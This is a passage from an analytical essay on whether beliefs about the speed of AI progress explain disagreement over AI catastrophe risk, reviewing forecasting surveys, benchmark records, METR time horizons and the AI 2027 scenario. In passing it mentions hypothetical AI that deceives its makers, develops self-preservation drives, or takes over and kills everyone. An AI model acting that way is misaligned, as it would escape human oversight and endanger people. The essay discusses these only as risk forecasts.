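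Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate the effect with "Blake", a sceptic, and "Yael", a concerned participant, who were the middle pair when they ranked all 121 possible pairs of opponents by how much the question would help. Blake put the risk of catastrophe at 0.2% and Yael at 22.9%, so they were 22.7 percentage points apart. If the evaluators did find these abilities, Yael would go up to 30.5% and Blake would hardly move, leaving them about 30 points apart. If the evaluators did not, Yael would come down to 19.4% and they would be about 19 points apart. Combining the pair's own forecasts gives a 22% chance of the alarming result, so the expected gap is

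0.22 × 30.3 + 0.78 × 19.2 ≈ 21.6 points.

That is about one point less than before. Rosenberg and colleagues, who measure disagreement on a logarithmic scale, put the reduction at 1.2 points, or about 5%. Most of the reduction would come from Yael becoming less worried if the alarming result did not appear by 2030.

So seven years of news would probably not settle the argument. But the researchers did not ask how people would react to several surprises together, and a decade of very fast progress would bring many.

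### Dates four centuries apart

The sceptics and the concerned group disagreed much more about the longer run. The researchers asked when AI would displace humans as the main force determining the future, with at least as much power over us as we had over other species in 2023. The concerned group's median answer was 2045 and the sceptics' was 2450. Three of the 11 sceptics said this would never happen.

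The sceptics expected powerful AI by 2100 but thought it would take another 350 years to take charge, for several reasons. AI that could do 95% of mental work might still need people for a long tail of important tasks, as self-driving cars have. Robots might lag far behind software, and the sceptics thought an AI would need physical abilities to gain power in the physical world. People might also decide not to use powerful AI widely, or find it too expensive. The median sceptic gave that outcome a 20% chance by 2100, compared with 4% for the median concerned participant.

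One sceptic, "James", said that his view of the risk "would be substantially different" for the 22nd, 23rd or 24th century, and others in the group seem to have thought similarly. The researchers asked about a wider set of bad outcomes, including extinction, a halving of the population and a very large fall in human well-being. The concerned group put the chance of at least one of these at 35% before 2100 and 40% over the next thousand years. The sceptics' figures were 7.6% and 30%. The concerned group thought that any such disaster would probably happen this century, whereas the sceptics thought the danger was spread over many centuries.

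This is good evidence that beliefs about speed do divide the groups, if speed includes the time between AI that can do most mental work and AI that could overpower everyone. Rosenberg and colleagues list how long AI will take to far exceed humans in every relevant domain as one of the main reasons the groups disagree. The others are how often AI systems will develop goals that could lead to extinction, whether killing everyone would stay difficult for an advanced AI, and how well society will respond.

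The groups in the study largely agree that powerful AI will come this century, so its arrival date is not the crux of their disagreement. They differ by four centuries on when AI could take over, which may well be a crux.

The second claim needs some caution because the answers mix a forecast of capability with a forecast of control. Someone who expects people to keep control of extremely capable AI will answer "2450" or "never" to a question about AI displacing humans, however fast they think AI will improve. Part of the 405-year gap may therefore reflect the disagreement about danger rather than different expectations about the speed of progress.

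The near-agreement over a thousand years may also be due in large part to disasters short of extinction. The sceptics' median probability of a large fall in well-being through human misuse of AI by 2100 was 4%, higher than the concerned group's 2%. Their median for AI intentionally causing human extinction by 2100 was 0.02%, compared with the concerned group's 12%. The gap on extinction might also close over a longer period, but the thousand-year figures can't show whether it does, because they combine extinction with other disasters.

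The two groups also disagreed about how quickly the world changes in general. The sceptics tended to start by assuming that it usually changes slowly, and distrusted arguments with many steps. The concerned group started from the extinction of many large animals after humans arrived. Each group said it would learn most by 2030 from whether people like themselves had changed their minds. If three of five well-known alignment researchers halved their estimates of the risk, the concerned group's median estimate would fall to 6%, while the sceptics' would not change. Better forecasts of AI progress might do little to resolve this kind of disagreement.

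### The same experts in a slow world and a fast one

Another way to test whether speed matters is to ask the same person about futures with slow and fast AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute now does this with a much larger group. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) introduced LEAP, a panel of 339 experts from industry, academia and policy who make forecasts every month. Superforecasters and members of the public answer many of the same questions.

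In LEAP's ninth forecasting wave (19 May to 10 June 2026), panellists considered an AI-caused catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's people within five years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports their median forecasts.

| Median expert's forecast of an AI catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress to 2030: AI is a capable assistant | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
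| Rapid progress to 2030: AI matches or beats the best humans at mental and physical work | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Rapid progress is associated with five times the risk over the whole century. In their written reasons, both optimists and pessimists said that faster progress leaves policymakers and society less time to adapt. The pace of progress made less difference to forecasts of cybercrime, a more ordinary harm. The median expert expected Americans to report $70 billion in cybercrime losses to the FBI in 2031 after rapid progress, about 50% more than the $46 billion expected after slow progress.

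LEAP's factor of five and the 2023 study's factor of 170 measure different things, so comparing them doesn't show that speed is a minor matter. Suppose Anna puts the risk at 5% if progress is slow and 25% if it is rapid, while Ben puts it at 0.05% and 0.25%. Rapid progress multiplies the risk by five for both of them, but at either speed Anna's estimate is 100 times Ben's. If Anna expects rapid progress and Ben expects slow progress, their forecasts are 25% and 0.05%, a 500-fold gap. Agreeing about speed would reduce the gap to 100-fold, so most of their disagreement would remain even though speed greatly affects each person's estimate.

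LEAP's factor of five is like the change within Anna or Ben, while the factor of 170 is a crude measure of the distance between them. The figures also concern different events, because a disaster that killed 15% of humanity would count for LEAP but would be nowhere near an existential catastrophe. LEAP was not set up to bring together two opposed groups, but its experts still disagreed. According to its 2025 report, about half of the total variation in their forecasts came from this disagreement and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty, so forecasts with a median of 10% can still range very widely.

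The factor of five also doesn't show how much danger speed itself causes. A conditional forecast is what someone would believe if they learned that progress had been rapid, and they would infer other things from that news too. A world with superhuman AI in 2030 is probably also one where companies raced, investors kept paying and governments did little to slow them down. Those conditions may account for some of the extra eight percentage points. Rosenberg and colleagues give a similar example about regulation. New AI rules might make the world safer, but a forecaster who heard that Congress had passed them could become more worried, because something alarming had probably led Congress to act.

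For the same reason, the LEAP figures do not measure the benefit of a deliberate slowdown. The institute says only that the scenarios allow it to "partially identify" the additional risk from rapid progress.

### The dispute over LEAP's scenarios

LEAP's scenarios had already caused an argument. In the panel's first survey, in 2025, panellists read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid progress by the end of 2030. They predicted what percentage of the panel would, at that date, choose each description as the best match for what had happened. The average expert's answer for the rapid scenario was 23%, which the institute reported as a 23% chance of rapid progress.

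Critics on the Effective Altruism Forum pointed out that a predicted share of votes is not a probability. Someone who expects a candidate to get 55% of the vote may be 90% sure that she will win. Similarly, a panellist who was almost certain that rapid progress was coming, but expected colleagues to disagree over the description, might have answered 60%.

A researcher at the Forecasting Research Institute defended the method at first, partly because it let the institute reward accurate answers to a question that would otherwise be hard to settle. The institute later changed the wording, and its report now states that the average expert thinks 23% of panellists will choose the rapid scenario. It also corrected *Introducing LEAP*, its announcement of the panel, where a comment credits a blogger called titotal with a full analysis of the error.

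The critics also objected that the slow scenario wasn't slow. In it, AI can handle about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and can make a song that listeners rate as highly as one from a major record label. Panellists couldn't choose a slower scenario. The institute's researcher replied that panellists only had to choose the best match, so the slow scenario also covered worlds with less progress. He added that some panellists thought the slow scenario had already come true.

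Wave 9 asked for probabilities of catastrophe directly, so the point about vote shares does not affect those forecasts. The complaint about the slow scenario still matters. If Wave 9 used a similar description, the 2% figure is for a world where AI keeps improving until it is a very good assistant, and experts might give a lower figure for a world where progress stopped in 2025. AI may also have reached the slow scenario's level early. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), METR found in May 2026 that a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model could complete software tasks of about three hours with 80% success. It was probably close to completing half of eight-hour tasks, more than four years before the scenario's date.

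### The public expects slower progress but likes AI less

In LEAP's spring 2026 surveys, the groups that expected more AI progress were less gloomy about AI, the opposite of what we would expect if believing in rapid progress made people gloomy. In the table, the dates and the views of AI's overall effect come from Wave 8 (20 April to 11 May), and the harm forecasts come from Wave 9. A major harm event is one in which AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage.

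| | Public | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median year when AI completes eight-hour software tasks with 80% success | 2037 | 2030 | 2028 |
| Median chance of a major harm event by 2050 | 35% | 62% | 70% |
| Share who expect AI's overall effect on the US over 20 years to be positive | 42% | 57.5% | 69.8% |

Of the three groups, the public expected the slowest progress and the fewest disasters, and was the least positive about AI. Superforecasters expected the fastest progress on this measure and were the most positive, although they also thought a major harm event was more likely than the other groups did. If AGI arrives this century, their median date for it was 2047, compared with 2050 for the experts.

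These views are compatible. An accident that killed 60 people would be terrible, but a technology can cause several such accidents and still do more good than harm, as aviation has. A person can also think AI will probably be good for the country and still see a 5% chance of catastrophe. So the last row of the table measures something different from fear of extinction. Comparing three groups that differ in many other ways also can't establish causation. But the figures are evidence against the simple explanation that people dislike AI because they believe the predictions about its progress.

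Much of the public's unease seems to be about what AI will do to people's minds and relationships. 37% of the public thought AI would make people better at making difficult decisions and 39% thought it would make them worse, while 58% of experts expected an improvement. About two-thirds of the public expected AI to make people worse at forming meaningful relationships. The experts agreed, but only half of the superforecasters did. These worries don't depend on AI getting much better than it is now.

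LEAP may eventually provide better evidence, because it surveys the same people repeatedly. In summer 2025 and spring 2026, panellists forecast how AI's impact by 2040 would rank on Nate Silver's Technological Richter Scale, where level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity. Among people who answered both times, the average forecast rose from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts, from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters and from 7.18 to 7.25 for the public. If the panellists who raised their forecasts most also became more worried about catastrophe, that would come closer than any single survey can to showing that expecting more from AI causes worry.

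### Tools and agents

A large survey could also help, by comparing each researcher's expected dates with their fears. The obvious candidate is the series run by AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI. Its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) reached 2,778 researchers. According to AlexChalk's *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?* (2025), the median respondent gave about a 5% chance to extremely bad outcomes such as human extinction. But a median risk and a median date can't show whether the researchers with the earliest dates are the most worried.

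AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024. It promised the results soon in its *FAQ*, and Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, was still saying they would come soon at the end of July 2025. In December 2024 the group published a related report, *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024), about how to interpret the dates that researchers gave in the earlier surveys. The report does not cover how those dates relate to fear.

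Field's survey of 111 AI experts is far smaller, but it examines how people's beliefs relate to one another. The answers fell into two clusters. People in one cluster saw AI as a controllable tool and tended to think that future AIs would have no goals of their own, that people could always turn them off, and that others were exaggerating the risk of catastrophe. People in the other cluster saw AI as an uncontrollable agent. They expected advanced systems to develop drives for self-preservation and control, and thought that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

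These beliefs are about what kind of thing AI will be, and none of them involves a date. That fits the 2023 study, in which the goals of AI systems were one of the main sources of disagreement. But we can't conclude from the survey that these beliefs matter more than beliefs about speed, because it has no data on when respondents expect AGI.

The closest item was the statement "AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about", which 42% of respondents agreed with. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), safety researchers averaged 1.86, people in industry 2.93 and academics 3.18. Safety researchers were also more inclined to believe that existing methods could produce AGI, averaging 3.57, compared with 2.40 for academics and 2.29 for people in industry. In this sample, the people most worried about AI seemed to see fewer obstacles to its progress, but safety researchers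 made up only about 9% of respondents, or roughly ten people.

The statement about distance also combines two claims, that AGI is far away and that it isn't worth worrying about. Stuart Russell, who compares AGI to aliens due to arrive in thirty to fifty years, could accept the first claim but would have to reject the statement because he disagrees with the second. Since responses to the statement partly reflect worry, we should expect them to correlate with other measures of worry, regardless of when people think AGI will arrive.

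Of the respondents, 42% thought AGI was too distant to worry about, and 77% thought technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. If the same people answered both questions, at least 19% agreed with both statements. Those answers are hard to reconcile, but these respondents may have had in mind catastrophes that don't require AGI, such as wars fought with autonomous weapons, which one respondent mentioned.

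The survey also included a small experiment in which Field gave each respondent one of four texts at random and asked for their views before and after reading it. One text came from *Situational Awareness* by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a vivid account of very rapid progress in the near future. Another was a magazine article on preventing the misuse of AI that mentioned neither AGI nor existential risk. If expecting rapid progress causes worry, a persuasive account of rapid progress should make readers more worried than the magazine article does.

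People's views hardly changed whichever text they read, and Field found no significant differences between the texts. But only 87 people reached the questions after the reading, or about 22 for each text, which is too few to detect a moderate effect. Some readers were also unconvinced by their text, and one complained that the authors "extrapolate naively" from a graph. If Aschenbrenner's readers didn't expect faster progress after reading him, their unchanged level of worry doesn't show how a change of mind about speed would have affected it.

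## What "overhyped" means, and what the forecasting record shows

Many people who are not worried about AI say it is overhyped. Hype means claims about a technology that go beyond the evidence, and these people may have different claims in mind. Some think AI products do less than the advertisements promise. Others think progress will be slower than its promoters expect, that investors pay too much for AI companies, or that the warnings of danger are exaggerated. Someone can believe any one of these and reject the rest. For example, a fund manager might sell her AI shares because she expects progress to be so rapid that cheap rivals will catch up with each new model before its developer can make a profit.

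Only the complaint that warnings are overhyped is directly about danger, and we have to judge it by the arguments for that danger. We can infer little about the long run from a disappointing product. A lawyer whose chatbot invents a court case has good reason to stop trusting it, but she hasn't learned what AI will be able to do in 2035. Faulty products can even be a reason for more concern, as they are for Gary Marcus, because people rely on them anyway.

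Slower progress affects long-run danger, but how much depends on how slow it is. If AI stops improving for good before it could overpower anyone, it will never take over. If it reaches that level in 2040 instead of 2030, people have ten more years to prepare, which on Joseph Carlsmith's analysis could lower the risk a lot without removing it. "Slower than promised" could describe either case, or a product that a chief executive promised within a year and delivered in two.

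### The fall in AI shares

A claim about the valuation of AI companies can tell us little about AI capability, as the stock market showed in autumn 2026. On 5 November, two days after the US midterm elections, the S&P 500 fell 4.4% and the technology-heavy Nasdaq entered a correction, a fall of at least 10% from its recent peak. *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (Stanciuc, 2026) linked the fall to voters' support for limits on data centres. *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day* (The Korea Times, 2026) reported that investors were also worried about financing and the returns on AI spending, but none of these concerns was that the models had stopped improving.

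Two weeks later the Nasdaq fell 10%, its worst week since 2020. Croucher (2026), in *The AI crash is what the revolution needs*, argued that investors were judging how companies pay for AI rather than the technology. In the same week Nvidia, which makes most of the leading AI chips, reported quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion, more than double that of a year earlier. Interest rates were high, and most of the big American cloud companies were spending more cash than they brought in. On the Friday of that week, a mathematician at Anthropic announced that he had proved the Riemann hypothesis with the company's AI model.

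Share prices can affect how dangerous AI becomes, because AI developers need money for computers. If lenders become less willing to fund them, developers will build fewer data centres and progress will probably slow. UBS analysts estimated that pauses in construction could put at risk about 30% of the US data-centre capacity expected to open in 2028. A collapse in AI investment would have reassured both sides in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 study. But investment can continue for a long time after share prices fall. The European Central Bank, as Croucher notes, cites forecasts that the largest US technology firms could spend a total of about $5.5 trillion by 2030.

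### Forecasts from before ChatGPT

The claim that progress will be disappointing is a prediction, and we can now check many earlier ones. Some of the most useful come from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the 2022 exercise in which specialists and superforecasters failed to change one another's minds. The 169 participants finished about a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. By 2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers, and the Forecasting Research Institute published the results in *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

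Four of the 38 questions were about how well AI would do on particular tests. The table gives the probability each group had assigned to what then happened.

| AI result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, multiple-choice questions on many academic subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of understanding long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
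| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, and the superforecasters were further off. This is weaker evidence than four independent misses would be, because anyone who failed to foresee how much language models would improve was likely to get all four questions wrong. But both groups greatly overestimated the growth of direct air capture, which removes carbon dioxide from the atmosphere, so they didn't underestimate technology in general. The median superforecaster predicted 0.32 million tonnes a year by 2024 and the median expert 0.60 million, while the actual figure was 0.01 million.

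People who were right about AI's progress are not necessarily more likely to be right about its dangers. The institute found correlations close to zero, none statistically significant, between accuracy on the 38 questions and beliefs about existential risk. The most accurate forecasters were not consistently more or less worried than the others.

So the record doesn't show that worried people are better forecasters, or justify dismissing their worry because superforecasters, who have the best general record, don't share it. But the absence of a correlation doesn't show that short-term skill is useless for judging long-term risk. Most of the 38 questions had nothing to do with AI, so someone could have been very good on AI and mediocre overall. The groups also differed little in accuracy, which makes it hard to detect a link between accuracy and anything else. And individual participants did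 no better than a simple rule that extended the current trend, so the tournament may not have revealed much skill.

The link is also likely to be weak because a forecast of a test score concerns only what AI will be able to do, while a forecast of extinction also depends on many other things. The sceptics in the 2023 study already expected powerful AI this century, so they could have been badly wrong about the olympiad and still had no reason to change their minds about AI's goals.

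### Forecasts for 2025

At the start of 2025, a project called AI Digest invited people to forecast how AI would develop that year. Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI trends, later compared the 421 sets of forecasts with what happened.

| Measure | At the time of the survey | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems; 1 is the human experts' baseline) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
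| SWE-bench Verified (repairing real software) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (professional hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (extremely hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's most important problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

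The forecasts of test scores were mostly close. The least accurate was for Cybench, a cybersecurity test, where AI scored 20 percentage points higher than the median forecaster expected. The forecasters also gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its risk rating from "medium" to "high" for its models' potential to help people make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, and it did. So two of their clearest underestimates were about abilities that people could use to cause harm.

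The forecasters, whom AI Digest recruited mainly through its newsletter and its posts on X, were not typical of the public or even of AI researchers. Half of them expected machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, and three-quarters thought there was more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to something extremely bad, such as human extinction. Their success suggests that people who take AI risk seriously can make sober forecasts about the next year. Within the group, those who expected such machines by 2030 did about as well as those who expected them later.

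### METR's time horizon

Much of the argument about the pace of AI progress now depends on a measure called the time horizon. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the AI testing group METR, introduced the measure and defined the 50% time horizon as how long people typically take to do tasks that an AI can complete with a 50% success rate.

To calculate it, METR estimates how long a human expert takes over each task in a large collection, most of them software tasks, and then gives the same tasks to an AI agent. Longer tasks are usually harder for the AI. As explained in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the researchers then fit a logistic curve, an S-shaped line that relates the length of a task to the agent's chance of success. One way to write it is

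P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b × log₂ t)),

where t is the human time and a and b are numbers chosen to fit the agent's results. The chance of success is 50% when log₂ t equals a/b, so the time horizon is 2^(a/b).

The same curve also gives an 80% horizon, which is much shorter. If b is 0.6, for example, an agent with a 50% horizon of ten hours has an 80% horizon of only about two hours. Neither figure measures how long the AI works, which may be a few minutes. A ten-hour horizon also doesn't mean that an AI can replace an employee for ten hours, because the employee's work may be nothing like METR's tasks.

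The horizon grew very regularly for years. METR (2026) estimated that it doubled every 196 days from 2019 to 2025, or grew about 3.6-fold a year. Growth then seemed to speed up. *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, recounts a guess that the 50% horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of 2026. Within weeks of that guess, METR estimated it at about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

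The forecaster did not take that 12-hour figure literally, with good reason. In January 2026, METR had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and had estimated the rest. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that errors in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, so the trend is much more reliable than any single horizon.

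Equal multiples of task length aren't equal steps in difficulty, either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. Tasks that take people 2 minutes were almost as hard for AI as tasks that take people 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. If anything, this makes the later part of the trend more impressive than it looks on the graph.

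### The AI 2027 scenario

The best-known forecast of very rapid progress is *AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and others published in April 2025. It follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, month by month. In early 2027 the company's AI takes over all its software writing, and by the end of the year AI doing AI research has produced superintelligence. The AI kills everyone in one of the story's two endings.

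The AI 2027 scenario contains many numbers, which makes it easier to check than most predictions. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo concluded in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that progress on the things they could measure had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace. At that rate, 12 months of progress in the scenario would take about 18 months. In July they raised their estimate to about 75%.

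Results varied a good deal around the average. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the $18 billion in the scenario. In the scenario, the best score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 72% to 85% by the middle of 2025, but the actual best score reached only 74.5%. AI was also speeding up software research less than the scenario had assumed. The grade for METR's time horizon depends on which forecast is used for comparison. Progress matched the path that the forecasters' model implied, but it was only 66% as fast as the curve they had originally published, which contained an error.

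Lifland and Kokotajlo are assessing their own predictions, and a good result helps their organisation's reputation. To their credit, they published the predictions in advance and reported a result that counts against them. The larger limitation is that 2025 is an ordinary year in the scenario. The events that made the scenario famous, in which AI research suddenly accelerates and the AI deceives its makers, come later. A forecaster could have predicted 2025 perfectly and still be wrong about those later events.

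### Todd's scoring

Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030. Many readers accused him of believing the hype. In October 2026 he reviewed the forecasts of the previous 18 months in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026), and concluded that his own had been too slow.

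In August 2025, as a member of the LEAP panel, he had predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026. The best score was already 40% at the end of 2025, and by September 2026 it was 94%. Most forecasters expected METR's 80% horizon to reach three hours by the end of 2026, but it did so in April. Superforecasters thought that OpenAI and Anthropic would have combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of the year, but it had passed $100 billion by July.

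According to Todd, superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress the most, and AI experts underestimated it somewhat less. Only the leaders of AI companies tended to be too optimistic, and only slightly. He suggests that when they said something would happen in six months, it would have been reasonable to expect it in six to eighteen months.

Todd had a reason to want this result, since it vindicates an article that people had criticised. He also chose which forecasts to discuss. However, he reports that his revenue forecast of $225 billion may turn out too high, and that only two of his five formal forecasts fell outside the range he had given, both because they were too slow. At the start of 2025, respondents to the AI Digest survey, who were self-selected and rather worried, correctly expected AI to score 40% on FrontierMath by the end of that year. Eight months later, Todd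 expected less than 40% by the end of 2026, even though he was more optimistic about AI's abilities than most of the LEAP panel.

He gives two explanations for his mistakes. AI had started to improve faster in 2024, and he forecast a rate between the old trend and the new one in case the change didn't last. He also misjudged how test scores rise. When a score is low and growing exponentially, going from 2% to 4% is as big a step as going from 10% to 20%, so a benchmark can look hopeless for AI until shortly before AI solves most of it.

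### Mathematics in autumn 2026

Progress in mathematics came decades earlier than forecasters expected. In AI Impacts' survey of December 2024, the median AI researcher thought that AI wouldn't solve a problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems until about 2054, according to Todd. The Millennium Prize problems are seven questions for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each in 2000. OpenAI solved one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, in September 2026. In October it released more than 700 further results at once.

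Even then, superforecasters gave only a 10% chance that anyone would solve another Millennium problem by the end of the year. On 20 November Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with the company's model Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers and had been open since 1859. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* that the proof runs to 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day with several proof-checking programs.

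In July 2025 Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, predicted this kind of progress, and Gary Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy". Marcus's dismissal has held up badly, but sceptics can reasonably reply that success in mathematics may not carry over to other tasks. Mathematics suits AI unusually well because a computer can check whether a proof is right, and developers can use that check to train the system on huge numbers of attempts. Williams suggests that AI could solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding.

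Yudkowsky described the Riemann hypothesis as the one result that people had named in advance as a canary for dangerously advanced AI. He probably had in mind the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* imagined an AI that is asked to prove the hypothesis and turns the solar system into computers to do it. Claude helped to prove it, and no such disaster followed. Bostrom's AI was far more powerful than Claude and nobody could stop it, so the proof doesn't refute his argument, but an AI evidently doesn't need to be that powerful to solve the problem. Someone who would have treated the proof as a sign of imminent catastrophe needs a separate reason to think that an AI able to find it would also be able to take over, or want to.

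### Missed deadlines

Sceptics can point to failed predictions by the people who build AI. *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a website by AI Forecast Ledger, records prominent forecasts and checks them. By August 2026 it had settled five, and four were wrong. Elon Musk had said that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, Sam Altman had said that AI agents would join the workforce that year, and Dario Amodei had predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code. The oldest of the four was from Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, who said in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years. The number of radiologists in the US rose by 17% between 2014 and 2023.

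The one success was Yudkowsky's bet with Paul Christiano that AI would win gold at the mathematical olympiad by 2025. Both men are very worried about AI, so this is another case of people with similar fears disagreeing about how fast it would progress.

Four failures out of five is a poor record, but the site deliberately collects the "loudest" predictions, which are likely to be the most extreme. Some of the failures were also matters of timing. AI wasn't writing 90% of all code in 2025, but by 2026 it was writing most of the code at the major AI companies. Hinton's mistake was only partly about how well machines read scans. The site judged him by the number of working radiologists, which also depends on hospitals, regulators and patients.

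For part of 2025, sceptics of rapid AI progress seemed to be winning the argument. GPT-5 disappointed many people that summer. In October Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, told Dwarkesh Patel that he expected useful agents to take much longer than enthusiasts thought, and described the bottleneck as "actually making it work." FutureSearch (2025), a forecasting company that had contributed to *AI 2027*, cited the interview in support of slower progress. It had predicted from the start that AI would take about three times as long to surpass human programmers as its co-authors expected. The rise in METR's time horizon a few months later weakened the case for slower progress, at least for tasks that a computer can mark.

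AI has also had little visible effect so far on economic output or total employment. This counts against anyone who promised an economic transformation by now, but not much against Todd or most other forecasters, who expected the economy to carry on largely as normal for a while. Optimists and sceptics about capability mostly made the same prediction, so we can't use its success to judge which of them is right.

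### Benchmarks and real work

The sceptics' best evidence comes from inside the AI companies. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that, by the company's own measurements, it had met its own target of building an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports more detailed figures that OpenAI published two months later. OpenAI's agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help, and failed at 75% of complex coding tasks in inference (running a trained model). Both announcements can be true, because some long tasks are routine and some short ones are very hard.

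The technology writer Ramez Naam compared these figures with the forecasts in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026). He estimated from benchmark scores that the best AI should have had an 80% time horizon of 26.7 hours at the start of September. That was 133 times OpenAI's figure for its own work, which was therefore about 12 minutes. The gap had grown since June.

A ratio that large probably overstates the difference. Naam discusses the objection that some of the tasks people give to AI at work may be impossible. If nobody can do one request in six, even a perfect worker succeeds only 83% of the time, so a very small weakness is enough to bring the 80% horizon close to zero. Benchmark designers try to remove impossible tasks. But such tasks are unlikely to explain the whole gap, and Naam is surely right that messy work is harder for AI than tidy work.

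METR has come to a similar view. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warned in METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. The researchers had added longer and more open-ended tasks. In one, they asked AI models to design new tests for AI, and METR's staff judged none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

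This gap matters for the feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research. If AI can write the code but can't choose a promising question, human judgment will limit the pace. Some evidence suggests the loop is working anyway. METR estimated that Anthropic's benchmark scores had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, and thought AI was probably responsible for much of the gain (EconoTimes, *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025*, 2026). But METR had no decisive evidence of the cause, and Naam complains that Anthropic made METR remove the most compelling evidence from the published version.

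Poor judgment in AI systems is only partly reassuring. A system that can't plan well in unfamiliar situations would be less able to take control from people. It would also be less useful for alignment research, where it is often hard to tell whether an idea is any good. But success at hacking is easy to check, since the attacker either gets in or doesn't. Developers can therefore train AI to hack much as they train it to do mathematics, and AI may gain dangerous abilities well before it has good judgment.

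### Politics is harder to predict

People who have forecast AI's abilities well have done much worse on its effects on society. Nardo (2026) makes this point in *Forecasting alpha is running out* about Kokotajlo's 2021 predictions, *What 2026 Looks Like*. Kokotajlo foresaw chatbots, models that reason by writing notes to themselves, and AI agents. He also expected a great surge of AI propaganda and an internet divided into separate ideological worlds, but the surge was smaller than he feared and the division didn't happen. *AI 2027* has a similar weakness. In its scenario, China brings its AI laboratories together under central control by mid-2026, but DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai are still competing.

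Forecasters usually predict capability by extending a trend, but no comparable trend exists for how voters will react to a serious accident or whether the US and China will negotiate. Carlsmith's later premises depend heavily on reactions like these. In the cases Nardo lists, the forecaster was roughly right about the technology but too pessimistic about how propagandists would use it.

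## The claim that warnings of danger are a sales pitch

Many of the people who warn about AI also build it. By autumn 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public, and critics suspected that frightening talk about AI would help the sale. They argue that AI companies gain from seeming to build something immensely powerful, that they issue warnings for that gain, and that the warnings are therefore no evidence of danger.

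Even if all three steps were right, AI could still be dangerous. We would only have lost one reason for thinking so.

### Criti-hype

Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society at Virginia Tech, coined the word "criti-hype" in 2021 for "criticism that both feeds and feeds on hype". He was complaining about critics outside the technology industry. Belshaw's *Criti-hype, a term I find both absurd and ugly-cute, like a pug* connects the word with an example from the writer Cory Doctorow. In Doctorow's example, Mark Zuckerberg tells investors that Meta is building a "mind-control ray", a technology with an amazing power to make people buy things. A critic who warns the public about the mind-control ray has believed the sales pitch and is spreading it. Vice later interviewed Vinsel on a podcast that applied the idea to AI.

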